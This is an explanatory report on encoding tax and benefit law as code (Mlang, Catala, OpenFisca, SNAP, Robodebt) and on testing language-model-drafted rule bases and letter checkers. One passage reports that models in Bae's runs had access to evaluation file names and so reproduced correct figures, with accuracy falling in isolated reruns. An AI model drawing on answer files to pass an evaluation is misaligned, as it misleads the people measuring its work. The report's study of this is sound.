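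DGFiP, the French tax authority, has calculated income tax since 1990 with a system written in its own programming language. Merigoux and colleagues put the system at 80,000 lines in that language plus 6,000 lines of handwritten C. *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* presented Mlang, a tool that translates the old code into modern languages and makes the handwritten C unnecessary. The researchers validated Mlang against DGFiP's private tests, and DGFiP began moving its production system to it. *Mlang*, code.gouv.fr's listing of DGFiP's own copy, describes the tool as "used to compute the income tax of French taxpayers".

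Mlang modernised the tooling but left the rules in a form that lawyers can't easily check. DGFiP publishes the rules, but a French article, *Catala* (2022), reproduces 17 lines and calls it "mission impossible" to work out which article of law they are meant to represent. For housing benefit, Merigoux (2022) found that one of the two official programs was public but unreadable, while the other was unpublished and in a proprietary language. *Experience report* describes the Catala team's effort to write its own version from the law. By March 2026 the team had completed proofs of concept with DGFiP and the family benefits agency, according to Université Paris-Saclay's *The “Catala” project receives the Scientific Interdisciplinarity Award* (2026). These are still some way from production use, and Catala's documentation warns that the compiler is unstable.

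OpenFisca, which started in France in 2011, has a simpler design and a wider reach. Each quantity, such as a family's housing benefit, is a formula written in Python, and each threshold is stored with the dates when it applied. Users can calculate results for the same household under last year's law or an unenacted reform. PolicyEngine, a nonprofit, built its models of American and British tax and benefits on a modified copy of OpenFisca's core. Its American model covers SNAP, so an outsider could use it to calculate results for the two households above. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) reports that PolicyEngine maintains several years of US tax rules by hand and compares the results with TAXSIM, an academic tax calculator.

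All these projects encoded laws that already existed. In 2018 New Zealand's government tried starting earlier, in an exercise called Better Rules. Policy officials, legislative drafters and programmers agreed on concepts and a diagram of the decisions, then wrote the text and the code from them. They practised on existing laws about holiday pay and property-tax rebates, but the method is meant for new ones. If drafters find an ambiguity before a bill passes, they can remove it, whereas someone encoding a finished statute has to choose a reading. British officials who had helped draft the Nationality Act suggested a similar use when Sergot and colleagues showed them the program in 1984.

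None of this code has the force of law, so the statute prevails if the two conflict. But a program that calculates tax bills for a whole country has more practical effect than a research prototype.

| Project | Who maintains it | Practical effect of its answers | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Nationality Act program | Nobody | None; the researchers never meant it as a working system | Finished experiment |
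| OpenFisca | Open-source contributors, including French public bodies | Estimates for the public and for policy analysts | In use |
| Catala | Inria, the French computer science institute | None outside trials | In development |
| French income-tax code and Mlang | DGFiP | Calculates actual tax bills | In use |
| Better Rules | No shared code to maintain; government staff ran the exercise | None; it is a way of drafting | Influential as a method |
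| Direct File fact graph | The IRS wrote and published it | Worked out returns that taxpayers then signed | Direct File closed; code still public |
| PolicyEngine | The nonprofit of the same name | Estimates for the public and for policy analysts | In use |

### What encodes well, and what needs a person

Amounts, dates and status categories encode well, because people who apply them to the same facts should get the same answer. Some categories that seem to require judgement can also be encoded. A SNAP office doesn't usually have to judge whether someone is disabled, because the rules define the term mainly by whether the person receives certain disability benefits. Another agency has already made that judgement, so the encoded rule needs only the result.

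Open-textured terms have clear cases, but also cases that nobody foresaw. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's standard example was a rule against vehicles in a park, which plainly covers a car but may or may not cover a bicycle. A programmer who encodes "good cause" for quitting a job can list illness and unsafe conditions, but a list can't settle whether a long commute counts after the only bus route closes. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites Australian commentators who say that only prescriptive rules convert easily to code, and that a person has to decide wherever the law calls for judgement.

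Vague wording doesn't always need a decision, though. SNAP's income rules begin by limiting the programme to households whose income is "a substantial limiting factor" in getting a more nutritious diet. This would be very hard to encode, but the numerical limits that follow seem to be there to apply it, so a programmer can reasonably leave it out. (That is an interpretation too, if an easy one to defend.)

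Many provisions combine a precise condition with a vague one. SNAP disregards income that is too infrequent or irregular to be "reasonably anticipated", up to $30 in a quarter. A program should check the dollar limit first. If someone received $45 in the quarter, the exclusion can't apply, however unpredictable the money was. If they received $25, the program has to refer the case to a caseworker, who decides whether the income could be reasonably anticipated.

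A program can also run the case both ways to find out whether the vague part matters. The man in San Diego was over the ordinary limit with his unemployment benefits and well under it without them, so the result of the gross test depended on whether the county could reasonably anticipate that the benefits would continue. If his wages alone had exceeded the limit, a program could have skipped the question. *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) describes a legal programming language, s(LAW), that works in a similar way. It returns several answers, depending on how someone resolves each ambiguity or exercises a discretion. Sergot and colleagues used an even simpler method. They attached the vague condition to the answer, so that Peter is a citizen "if he is of good character".

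Discretion can be encoded if an agency exercises it once for everyone. For example, each state may choose to leave some educational assistance out of SNAP income if its Medicaid programme does so. The state records the choice in its plan, and a programmer can make it a setting. By contrast, the Nationality Act let the Secretary of State replace a 12-month limit with six years "in the special circumstances of a particular case". Nobody can encode those decisions in advance, so Sergot and colleagues wrote one rule for the normal limit and another for the six-year limit, adding the condition that the Secretary of State had decided to apply it.

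Case law is probably the hardest to keep up with, because a court can change what a provision means without changing its text, and lawyers may then disagree about how far the ruling extends. The Nationality Act suited the 1983 experiment partly because it was too new to have any case law. For older statutes, the writer can list with each rule the court decisions its reading depends on, and someone has to watch for new ones.

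A lawyer needs to answer some of these questions only once, while a caseworker needs to answer others in every case. DGFiP's Catala project has useful labels for the lawyer's questions. Staff can mark an item "interpretation required" or "legal question", and a separate label shows that the authority has validated the interpretation. For the caseworker's questions, the code needs a third value besides true and false, meaning that a person has to decide. Otherwise the program will apply a default without anyone noticing. When a person has to decide, the program should show the caseworker the provision and the relevant facts, and store the answer with the person's name and reasons. Sometimes the law specifies whom to ask. For example, if it is unclear whether SNAP should count certain assistance that another programme pays to a third party, the state must apply to a regional office of the federal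 agency for a ruling.

### The dispute over interpretation

A programmer could avoid all these questions by encoding "reasonably anticipated" as "received in each of the last two months". The program would then run without interruption, but it would apply a rule that no legislature passed. Critics of rules as code worry about this kind of substitution. A legislature may leave a phrase open so that officials and courts can fit it to cases as they arise. Encoding the phrase gives it one meaning, chosen by a programmer, and the people affected may never learn that there was a choice. *One Vote, Several Parliaments* (2026) summarises the legal theorist Laurence Diver's work on what is at stake when code enforces rules, since code executes the same way every time and lacks a legal text's room for interpretation. Even Catala's handbook warns that automating the enforcement of law is "not neutral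 for the Rule of Law", and urges caution about automating anything except taxes and social benefits.

Supporters reply that agencies already do this out of public view. According to the Beeck Center's *Benefit Eligibility Rules as Code*, software developers do much of the interpretation and accuracy testing for American benefits programmes, and different states and organisations repeat the work. A 2016 law requires French agencies to publish their source code, but *Catala* reported six years later that some programs were still secret. *One Vote, Several Parliaments* used data from Italy's 2022 general election to show that different readings of ambiguities in the electoral law can produce different outcomes. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, wants governments to publish an official coded version of their rules so that each implementer doesn't have to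 interpret them afresh.

The reply is largely right about how agencies work now, and it makes a strong case for publishing their code but a weaker one for a single official version. When two states encode the same federal rule differently, the difference is evidence that someone may have misread it. A single version would remove that evidence, and caseworkers might come to treat it as the law. *Law at the Speed of AI* would limit this danger by leaving a provision's text and ordinary legal interpretation in place and giving the code only the authority that legislation grants it. Courts would still decide what the law means, but only after someone has noticed the problem, appealed, and reached a judge.

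A rule base that only checks letters can still influence decisions, though less than one that decides cases. If it contains the two-month version of "reasonably anticipated", it will flag every caseworker who reads the phrase more generously, and a busy caseworker may start reading it narrowly to avoid the flags. Leaving the term open prevents this but gives people more questions to answer. Encoding the $2,345 limit is much less risky, provided the programmer also accounts for the provision that covers the 67-year-old mother.

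## Testing whether the encoded rules match the law

If a SNAP rule base lacked the exception for elderly members, the check would confirm the reason in a model-written letter that wrongly refused the mother and daughter because their gross income was above $2,345. It would also flag a letter that correctly said their income did not disqualify them, and a caseworker who trusted the check might then change that letter to make it wrong. Somebody therefore has to test the rule base against the law before anyone uses it to check letters.

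### Reading the rules and trying cases

The obvious test is to have a lawyer or policy specialist read each rule next to its source. They don't need to know logical notation if the rules are shown in English. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Amazon Web Services that displays each rule as an English "if … then …" sentence. The system uses fixed templates to write these sentences because a language model might introduce new mistakes.

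Careful reading gives strong assurance when there are few rules, but the system produced 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables from a 274-page document. A reader is also likely to miss mistakes caused by two rules interacting, because each rule can look right when compared only with the paragraph it came from.

Specialists can also write test cases, which pair the facts about a household with the correct answer. The most useful cases are just on either side of a limit or an exception, because a slightly wrong rule gives the right answer almost everywhere else. For example, a program that rounds the SNAP limit down to $2,344 will still treat households on $1,500 and $4,000 correctly. A short list for the gross income test might look like this:

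| Household of two | Month of application | Gross income | Correct result | Mistake it would catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 34 | October 2026 | $2,345 | Passes | Rounding the limit down |
| Both 34 | October 2026 | $2,346 | Fails | Setting the limit a dollar too high |
| 34 and 67 | October 2026 | $2,400 | Test does not apply | Leaving out the exception |
| 34 and 59, turning 60 on October 20 | October 2026 | $2,400 | Test does not apply (in Louisiana's manual) | Using the person's current age |
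| 34 and age missing | October 2026 | $2,400 | Undetermined | Treating a missing age as under 60 |
| Both 34 | September 2026 | $2,300 | Fails | Using October's limit for September |

The last case fails because the limit for two people was $2,292 until the end of September 2026. A rule base that stored only the current limit would flag a correct September refusal as an error. Households can appeal weeks or months after a decision, so a checker will often review decisions made under last year's figures.

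The program also has to choose rules by the period they govern, because the newest document published before a decision may not apply yet. The IRS publishes many of its inflation-adjusted amounts in the autumn before the tax year they govern, so a program that used the latest amounts in December would apply next year's figures. In *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, Jinhyung Bae found that using the previous year's law changed the tax by at least 1% on half of a set of invented American returns. The tests therefore need cases from before and after each change in the law.

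Test cases are still useful after the rules pass. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes a system that reruns all of the specialists' cases whenever someone revises a rule, so that fixing one provision doesn't break another unnoticed. A language model also grades the rules, but the paper treats those grades as weaker evidence because they measure consistency with the model's own rubric. An agency could start with borrowed cases. *benefits as code* (2026), a public collection for SNAP, Medicaid and four other American programmes, used 199 cases to test language models.

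### The denied-boarding contradiction

Test cases catch only the mistakes somebody thought to look for. A solver can search for others, including conflicting rules. Bayless and colleagues found an example when they had a language model encode Ryanair's refund policy.

The policy begins with a broad statement that passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated are not entitled to a refund. Later it lists special circumstances in which they are, including being denied boarding. The model made a separate rule out of each. In the notation used for SNAP, they were:

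Implies(And(FlightOperated, Not(PassengerTravelled)), Not(RefundEligible))

Implies(DeniedBoarding, RefundEligible)

Suppose the airline turns a passenger away at the gate and the flight leaves without her. The first rule denies her a refund and the second grants one. When the researchers tested the statement that she is eligible, the system reported that the facts were impossible under the rules and listed the two rules responsible. The error was in the rule base, since the statement was correct. As with the SNAP gross test, the remedy is to add a condition to the first rule, here "and not denied boarding".

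The simplest search for contradictions would have missed this. Both rules can be true together as long as no such passenger exists, so a solver that receives only the rules will find no conflict. The tester has to add the passenger's facts and run the solver again, and do the same for other combinations of facts. The solver can generate the combinations, but a person has to say which of them can happen. (A passenger can't both travel and not travel, for example, so it is no defect if the rules exclude that.)

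Vetting also turned up questions the policy didn't answer. It said passengers "may be entitled" to a refund if their flight was delayed by at least five hours, but not whether this included passengers who waited and then travelled. The policy was also unclear about deaths that occurred on the day of travel rather than before it. Only the airline can settle these questions, but a tester can stop the model from accidentally settling them.

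The researchers then compared the rule base before and after a person spent several hours correcting it. Their test set had 62 items, 44 of which were valid answers to customers' questions or valid statements about the policy.

| | Before human vetting | After human vetting |
|---|---|---|
| Valid answers accepted | 11 of 44 (25.0%) | 20 of 44 (45.5%) |
| Invalid answers wrongly approved | 2 | 0 |

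These results are encouraging but rest on one policy and very few cases. Only about a third of the tests were held out, so the person vetting the rules could have used the rest to find and fix mistakes, which probably inflates the results in the second column. With only 18 invalid answers, a system that wrongly approved 15% of such answers would still have about a one in 20 chance of approving none. The vetted rule base still rejected more than half of the valid answers. Some of those rejections may have come from the translation of the answers into logic, which vetting the rules only partly fixes.

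### Encoding the same law twice

If two people encode a provision separately, a solver can find the cases where their versions give different results. For example, the first attempt at the SNAP income rules had no exception for elderly members, and the corrected version does. When a tester uses the solver to search for a household that only one version bars, it returns one with gross income over the gross limit, net income within the net limit, and an elderly or disabled member. The mother and daughter fit that description, so the solver can find cases like theirs without anyone having to think of them in advance.

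*By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (Vernie and Grabmair, 2026) compared nine language models' encodings of ten provisions of EU law. The models had divided the provisions into different concepts, so one of the nine, Claude Opus 4.6, first matched the concepts across encodings. The researchers could check these matches for consistency but not for correctness. Among pairs of encodings with enough in common to compare, about half gave different results on at least one case. Pairs that shared more of their structure did so slightly more often, so similar structure is weak evidence that two encodings will give the same results.

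One disagreement reflected a real dispute about the law. Eight models split evenly over whether the EU's AI Act bans a police system that sorts people by race based on their faces, and the European Commission's guidelines and civil-society groups also read the relevant exception differently. Other disagreements came from plain errors. For example, one model, Kimi K2.5, required two conditions in the rules on unfair contract terms where either was enough.

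But Kimi and another model, GLM-5.1, shared an error in that provision: both treated one way of showing that a customer had no chance to negotiate a term as the only way. Comparing their encodings could not have revealed the error because both contained it. People who trained together or who consult the same handbook can also share errors. According to Bae's survey, legally trained people who encoded parts of Australia's Copyright Act produced different results unless they agreed on the key terms first. Agreeing first makes the code more consistent, but it also hides the places where the law is unclear. It would be better for the two encoders to work alone and then discuss their differences.

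An outsider can use the same method on software whose code is secret. In *Exposing Error in Poverty Management Technology* (2020), Nel Escher and Nikola Banovic studied the online tools people use to check whether they might qualify for benefits. According to the abstract on the Digital Government Hub, they generated test households, automatically entered each one into a tool and recorded the result, wrote their own code from the eligibility guidelines, and looked for households where the results differed. Using households modelled on census data, they found major errors in a real screening tool and gave examples that anyone could reproduce.

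Such errors are otherwise hard to notice. A person whom a screening tool wrongly turns away may never apply, so there is no refusal letter and nothing to appeal. An audit like this still depends on the auditors' reading of the guidelines, and if the tool conflicts with that reading, the audit can't show which is wrong. In France, comparing encodings of family benefits exposed a mistake, but later accounts disagree about which software contained it. *Closing the Loop* (2026) places it in the family benefits agency's official software, and Bae places it in OpenFisca.

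### Comparing the rules with real decisions

A second encoder reads the same text as the first, but a decided appeal provides facts and a result that neither encoder supplied. The tester enters the facts found by the judge or hearing officer, runs the version of the rules in force at the time, and compares the results. The San Diego hearing could be used to test CalFresh rules, but it would be an easy test because the man's income was over both possible limits. Close cases are more informative. Some mismatches are likely to come from the decision rather than the encoded rules, because hearing officers make mistakes and a written decision may omit a fact that the rules need.

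Bae's study used a much larger set of real outcomes. Korean law gives small and medium-sized firms various benefits, and listed firms state in each annual report whether they qualify. Bae, who is not a lawyer, encoded the definition of such firms and compared the results with 10,901 of these statements from 2015 to 2023. The results matched 89.1% of the statements.

The comparison was most useful for finding out which parts of the law mattered. In the reports for 2015 to 2017, agreement was 83% to 86% until Bae encoded one transitional provision, which raised it to about 90%. Korea had changed the size test in 2015, and this provision let firms that qualified under the old test keep their status until March 31, 2018. It appears in the notes at the end of an amendment, outside the main text of the statute and the decree. A careful encoder who read only the current definition would have missed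 it, and a second encoder might well have missed it too.

The records also help with a dispute over the transitional provision, which can be read as giving a firm a further three years' grace when its protection ends, or as giving it none. The two readings give different answers in 189 of the firms' statements, and 130 of those fit the second reading. That is evidence of how firms understood the rule, although firms assess themselves and some seem to have copied the previous year's sentence. A court could still disagree with their reading.

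Bae examined 60 of the remaining mismatches. About a third involved a test of who owns the firm, which the rule base left out, and about a quarter involved grace periods that began before the data did. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from missing facts and an omitted rule, and much less from misreading the rules Bae encoded.

### When models draft the rules

Language models can now draft a rule base in minutes, so most of the work is now testing. Kennan, Garcia Guevara and Goodman of Georgetown University's Beeck Center tried this in four experiments on SNAP and Medicaid policy from seven states, from June 2024 to February 2025. Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* summarises the experiments.

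In the first, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and GPT-4o about eligibility. All three did better when asked about one requirement at a time than about all at once. In the second, they gave GPT-4o the official policy documents. Its summaries were generally accurate but often incomplete, which is a serious fault in a rule base because a single missing exception makes it wrong.

In the third, GPT-4o filled in a template of rules for each state. Without the policy documents, it got all of the citizenship and work requirements right, which vary much less between states, but none of the income and asset limits. Adding the documents improved the results considerably. Without a fixed template, the output was unreliable because it changed too much with the wording of the request.

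In the fourth experiment, the researchers asked the model for working code. A simple request produced unstable code with incorrect results, while a detailed one produced code that ran better and was partly correct. The researchers also had the model summarize the policy, outline the logic from the summary, and write code from the outline. That code didn't run, because mistakes at each step carried over into the next.

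These models are now far out of date, so the results are weak evidence of what current ones can do. Newer models' knowledge of SNAP is still imperfect, though. In October 2026, the best model on Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026), which tests how well models help people navigate the programme, scored about 77%.

In *Translating Tax Law to Code with LLMs*, Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger (2025) built a benchmark from French tax and benefits provisions that lawyers and programmers had already translated into Catala. GPT-4.1 wrote code with valid syntax for 2% of the test provisions with no examples to follow and 89% with 16 examples. The best models they trained further on Catala reached 93%.

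Valid syntax means only that the code follows the grammar of the language. The researchers didn't run the code on test cases, and their other scores measured how closely it resembled the human version. Resemblance is a poor guide to whether a rule is right. One model wrote "up to and including April 30" where the reference had "before May 1", and lost marks even though the two mean the same thing. In a housing-benefit rule, a model produced almost the right code but ended it on December 31, 2023 instead of October 1, so the program would have applied an expired amount for three months. The text the model received didn't contain the correct date, and the model made one up. In another provision, it left out an exception that the text explicitly stated.

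Newer work does run the code, with much better results. *Law And Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026) turns American tax forms and their instructions into a program with a separate function for each line. The system runs the program on returns whose correct figures are known for every line. If a line comes out wrong, a model rewrites that line's function and the system runs the program again. The finished program was then tested on 51 returns that certified accountants had written and the system had never used.

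With GPT-6, the program got every return right. When GPT-6 calculated the returns itself, with web search but without writing a program, it got 66% right. Translating the forms in a single pass, without repairs, got 95% right, so the repairs added little for the strongest model. They helped Claude Opus 5.5 more, raising its score from 52.5% to 85%. The small model Qwen 3.6 8B got no returns right with or without repairs.

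This is strong evidence that current models can draft calculation rules well when good test cases exist. However, tax forms are unusually easy to encode because the IRS has already interpreted the statute and divided the work into numbered lines. A benefits manual rarely comes with thousands of correct intermediate figures. Han and colleagues acknowledge that fifty-one returns can't test every combination of provisions.

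Bae's study shows that the choice of test answers can inflate a model's score. Bae gave Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash exactly the provisions it needed and had it encode the Korean rules. The results matched Bae's own encoding 98.9% of the time but the firms' statements only 89.0%. The first figure alone would make the drafting look nearly perfect, but the model had reproduced some of Bae's reading of the rules, including its mistakes.

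The model also shouldn't have access to the answers. Bae discarded a first round of runs after finding the names of evaluation files in 33 of its 78 logs. In that round, rules written without any legal text contained the correct revenue ceiling every time. When Bae repeated the runs in isolation, they contained it 60% of the time.

### Robodebt: an official encoding that was unlawful

Many benchmarks measure agreement with a government's own system, but this is not enough as a final test because the system can be wrong about the law. The best-known example is Australia's Robodebt, an automated scheme that the Department of Human Services began in 2015 to recover supposed overpayments of benefits.

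Australian law based unemployment benefit on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office's records typically gave only a total for the year. If the person didn't supply old payslips or bank statements, the department's system divided the total evenly across the fortnights and treated the average as the person's actual income in each one.

In a simplified example, the benefit is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100. Lee earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the year, then loses the job and claims the benefit for the other 13, with no earnings. Lee's pay for the year is A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight.

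| | Actual income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income counted in each fortnight on benefit | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Reduction in benefit | A$0 | A$450 |
| Correct benefit for the fortnight | A$550 | A$100 |
| Correct benefit for 13 fortnights | A$7,150 | A$1,300 |
| Benefit Lee received | A$7,150 | A$7,150 |
| Debt | A$0 | A$5,850 |

Lee reported everything correctly and owes nothing, but the system produces a debt of A$5,850 without making any arithmetic mistake. A letter saying that Lee's income was A$1,000 a fortnight would also pass a check against a rule base copied from the department's system.

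Ordinary testing could have missed the problem too. If Lee had earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year, the average would have equalled the actual income and the system would have given the right answer. The system would therefore pass a set of test cases in which everyone has steady pay. To expose the fault, testers need a case with uneven earnings and a correct answer worked out from the statute. People on unemployment benefit often have uneven earnings, so testers should have tried such a case among the first.

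In 2014, before the scheme began, government lawyers advised the department that averaging in this way didn't fit the legislation. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefits appeals, ruled in individual cases that an average alone could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal the rulings or change the system. In November 2019, in *Amato v Commonwealth*, the government conceded that a debt based on averaging was invalid, and it later agreed to repay more than A$700 million. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal".

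Comparing the system with decided appeals would have exposed the fault in 2017. But the tribunal didn't publish its decisions at that level, so outside researchers had little chance of making the comparison. The department had the decisions but kept sending the letters for more than two years.

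## Translating case facts and rationales into logic

Before a rule base can check a letter written in English, someone has to translate the letter and the facts of the case into the rule base's terms. Researchers now mostly use language models for this. A mistranslation can make a good letter fail the check or a bad one pass, even if every rule is right.

### One letter, claim by claim

Suppose the 34-year-old couple from the SNAP example apply again after changing jobs, and a model drafts this reply: "We refused your application because your pay of $1,150 twice a month is over the gross income limit of $2,345 for two people. You also left your last job without a good reason."

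The translator first splits the letter into claims. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) instructs a model to list the smallest self-contained assertions in a text, leaving out anything that doesn't affect whether the text is true. The model must also keep a claim in an explanation separate from the same claim elsewhere. A figure in a refusal letter may differ from the one in the file, and merging the two would hide the error.

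Next, the translator sorts the claims into facts, rules and conclusions. A program can compare the facts with the file and the rules with the rule base, while the solver tests whether the conclusions follow. The facts given to the solver have to come from the file. If the translator entered "over the limit" from the letter as a fact, the solver would start from the conclusion it was supposed to test.

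The translator then expresses each claim in the rule base's vocabulary:

| Claim in the letter | Kind | In the rule base's terms |
|---|---|---|
| The household has two members | Fact | HouseholdSize = 2 |
| The pay is $1,150 twice a month | Fact | GrossIncome = 1150 × paydays per month |
| The limit for two people is $2,345 | Rule | GrossLimit(2) = 2345 |
| Income over the limit bars a household (implied by "because") | Rule | Implies(GrossIncome > GrossLimit(HouseholdSize), Not(Eligible)) |
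| The couple's income is over the limit | Conclusion | GrossIncome > GrossLimit(HouseholdSize) |
| The couple are not eligible | Conclusion | Not(Eligible) |
| One of them left a job | Fact | LeftJob = true |
| The reason for leaving was not good | Judgement | None; a caseworker has to decide |

Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla used a program to pick out phrases such as "exceeds" and "terminated" from San Diego County's notice and match them to the most similar terms in a fixed vocabulary. The model o1 then had to write its formula using only listed terms. This puts the notice and the rules in the same vocabulary, but the most similar term may be the wrong one. For example, "take-home pay" would probably be matched to NetIncome, but SNAP calculates net income by subtracting its own deductions, not tax.

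*VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) lets the model declare new terms when the existing ones don't fit. A new term, TakeHomePay, would avoid the false match, but no rule uses it, so a false claim about take-home pay could never conflict with the rules.

Finally, the translator records anything it couldn't map, in this case the claim about the reason for leaving the job. Feng and colleagues' system marks a passage "untranslatable" after several failed attempts to translate it. If the translator dropped that claim instead, a report of "no conflict" would seem to cover the whole letter when it covered only the part about income.

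A translation can also use the right terms but have the wrong meaning. o1 translated San Diego's notice into the conditional "if gross income is over the limit, the applicant is not eligible." This omits the notice's other claim, that the man's income was over the limit. A solver given that formula, the manual's rule and an income of $500 would find no conflict with the refusal. The translator needs to add GrossIncome > GrossIncomeLimit(HouseholdSize) as a separate claim.

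Another formula in the same rule set has a worse flaw. California's manual requires students to have an exemption to be eligible, but the formula is Implies(Applicant_IsStudent, Applicant_HasStudentExemption), which means every student has an exemption. For a student without one, a solver would report a contradiction whether the county approved or refused. Of Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla's five categories, only student status had accuracy below 100% (it was 90%), though this formula may not be the cause.

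### One sentence, two verdicts

Two careful translators could also disagree about the couple's pay. "Twice a month" literally means 24 paydays a year, but people paid every two weeks, or 26 times a year, often say this too. San Diego County multiplied two-week pay by 2.167 to get a monthly figure.

| Reading of "$1,150 twice a month" | Monthly income | "Over the gross income limit of $2,345" |
|---|---|---|
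| Two paydays every month | $2,300.00 | Contradicted |
| A payday every two weeks | $2,492.05 | Entailed |

A payslip would settle the question, but a model translating the letter may not look for one. It might well choose the second reading because that makes the letter correct, just as people usually interpret each other in a way that makes sense of what was said. In a checker, this habit hides the kind of error the check is meant to find.

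The real notice from San Diego had the same problem, since it didn't specify which of two income limits it referred to. The hearing record doesn't clarify this, because the county's representative relied on both.

### Answering tax questions and translating them

The most direct evidence on how well models translate facts comes from SARA, a set of tax cases introduced in *A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering* (2020). It contains nine sections of the US tax code, edited to be self-contained and unambiguous, and 376 invented cases. In 276 cases, the question is whether a statement about the case is true, and in the other 100 it is how much tax a person owes. The researchers translated all the rules and cases by hand into Prolog, a logic programming language, so a program can answer every case correctly.

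The translation uses conventions that would be hard for a model to infer. A marriage is an event with two "agents". The agent is the child in a "son" relation and the parent in a "father" relation. In a payment, the payer is the agent and the recipient is the "patient", so a model that reversed these roles for a wage payment would record the employee as paying the employer.

The encoded rules could have used other conventions, as Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) point out in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, but a translation has to match the ones the rules do use. When GPT-4.1 translated both the rules and the facts without examples, it got 39 of the 100 tax calculations right. When it was given the hand-coded rules and five similar cases to imitate, it got 87 right. The examples account for only part of this gain, because the model also no longer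 had to translate the rules.

Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoners or Translators?*, compared two ways of using the same model. In one, the model read the statute and the case and answered directly. In the other, it translated the facts into Prolog, which applied the hand-coded rules. The researchers then changed the numbers in the cases by up to 30%, changed numbers in the rules, or did both, and used Prolog to work out the new answers. These are the percentages of correct answers on true-or-false questions that need arithmetic:

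| Model and method | Original | Cases changed | Rules changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, answering directly | 98 | 85 | 85 | 73 |
| GPT-5, translating | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, answering directly | 99 | 86 | 84 | 75 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, translating | 98 | 98 | 96 | 98 |
| GPT-4.1, answering directly | 80 | 82 | 81 | 84 |
| GPT-4.1, translating | 94 | 96 | 95 | 84 |

Translation is partly stable by design, because a change in the rules doesn't alter the facts that the model has to translate, and Prolog applies the new rules. This is a practical advantage for a programme like SNAP, whose limits change every October.

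The fall in the accuracy of GPT-5's direct answers is harder to interpret, because the false statements in the changed cases gave a tax figure only 1% to 5% away from the correct one, which may have made them harder than the originals. GPT-4.1 did slightly better on the true-or-false statements after the changes, but it got only 32% of the tax calculations right when both cases and rules had changed. A true-or-false score therefore seems a poor measure of whether a model worked out the tax.

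The calculation questions are probably a better guide. On those, GPT-5 fell from 80% to 74% when it answered directly and rose from 83% to 89% when it translated, but o4-mini fell from 85% to 70% when it translated. These models are no longer current, but Han and colleagues found a similar gap with GPT-6, which handled tax returns much better by writing a program than by calculating them itself.

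On the 172 questions without arithmetic, such as whether one person is another's dependent, all 12 models did better when they answered directly than when they translated the case into Prolog. GPT-5 got 90% right answering directly and 81% right translating. Prolog's reliable arithmetic doesn't help with these questions, and the model can still omit a fact or reverse a role when translating. Prolog also treats whatever it can't prove as false, so one omission can turn a yes into a no. Benefits offices may run into the same problem, because they have to decide similar questions, such as whether two people form one household.

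SARA has been public since 2020, so models may have seen its cases and answers during training, a problem called contamination. Kordjamshidi and colleagues tested for this with a multiple-choice quiz. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reworded a SARA case in four ways, replacing a few words with synonyms, such as "equivalent" for "equal". In the first round, the options were these four rewordings and "none of these", so a model's choices showed which positions it favoured regardless of the text. In the second round, the researchers put the original wording in a position that the model rarely chose.

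Suppose a model chose that position 10% of the time in the first round and 70% of the time once it held the original. The contamination score is the improvement over chance, divided by the largest improvement possible:

(0.70 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) = 0.67, or 67%

The lowest estimates were 90.5% for Gemini 3 Pro, 67.1% for GPT-5.2 at its medium reasoning setting, and 30.8% for GPT-4.1. This fits the table above, where Gemini 3 Pro's direct answers got worse after the changes and GPT-4.1's did not. The researchers acknowledge that the correlation doesn't establish the cause. A stronger model might also be better at guessing which wording sounds original, although the instructions for writing the synonyms were meant to prevent this.

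### What legal readers supply

SARA's edited statutes contain little of the ambiguity in real documents. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) used clauses from real confidentiality agreements. An earlier project had paired these clauses with statements and labelled each statement as entailed, contradicted or neutral. They relabelled 400 pairs under strict logic, under which a statement is entailed only if it can't be false when the clause is true. This changed 109 labels, including 71 from entailed to neutral and 18 from contradicted to neutral.

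For example, one clause lets the recipient use information only for the purpose for which the other party disclosed it. Under strict logic, this doesn't limit the recipient to purposes stated in the agreement, because the agreement might not state the purpose of the disclosure. A lawyer would probably assume that the agreement states it.

The two annotators, who had training in formal reasoning and worked from written guidelines, agreed on 81% of the labels. Most of their disagreements were over whether a statement was entailed or neutral, which depended on whether the conclusion needed an extra assumption.

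Wang and colleagues then tested five models. Each model first labelled the pairs directly, then translated them into logic. The researchers obtained two more labels from the formulas, one by running them through Z3, a widely used solver, and the other by asking the model to do this and report the result.

| Model | Direct answer | Model's report of the formal result | Solver's actual result |
|---|---|---|---|
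| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% |

For three of the models, using the solver was no real improvement on always choosing the most common label, which would have scored 48%. Broken code was part of the reason, since 23.6% of DeepSeek's translations and 28.7% of Llama's were still invalid after three rounds of repair. All of Claude's translations were usable. Neutral pairs wrongly labelled as entailed fell from 20.3% of the sample when Claude answered directly to 3.9% when the solver determined the label.

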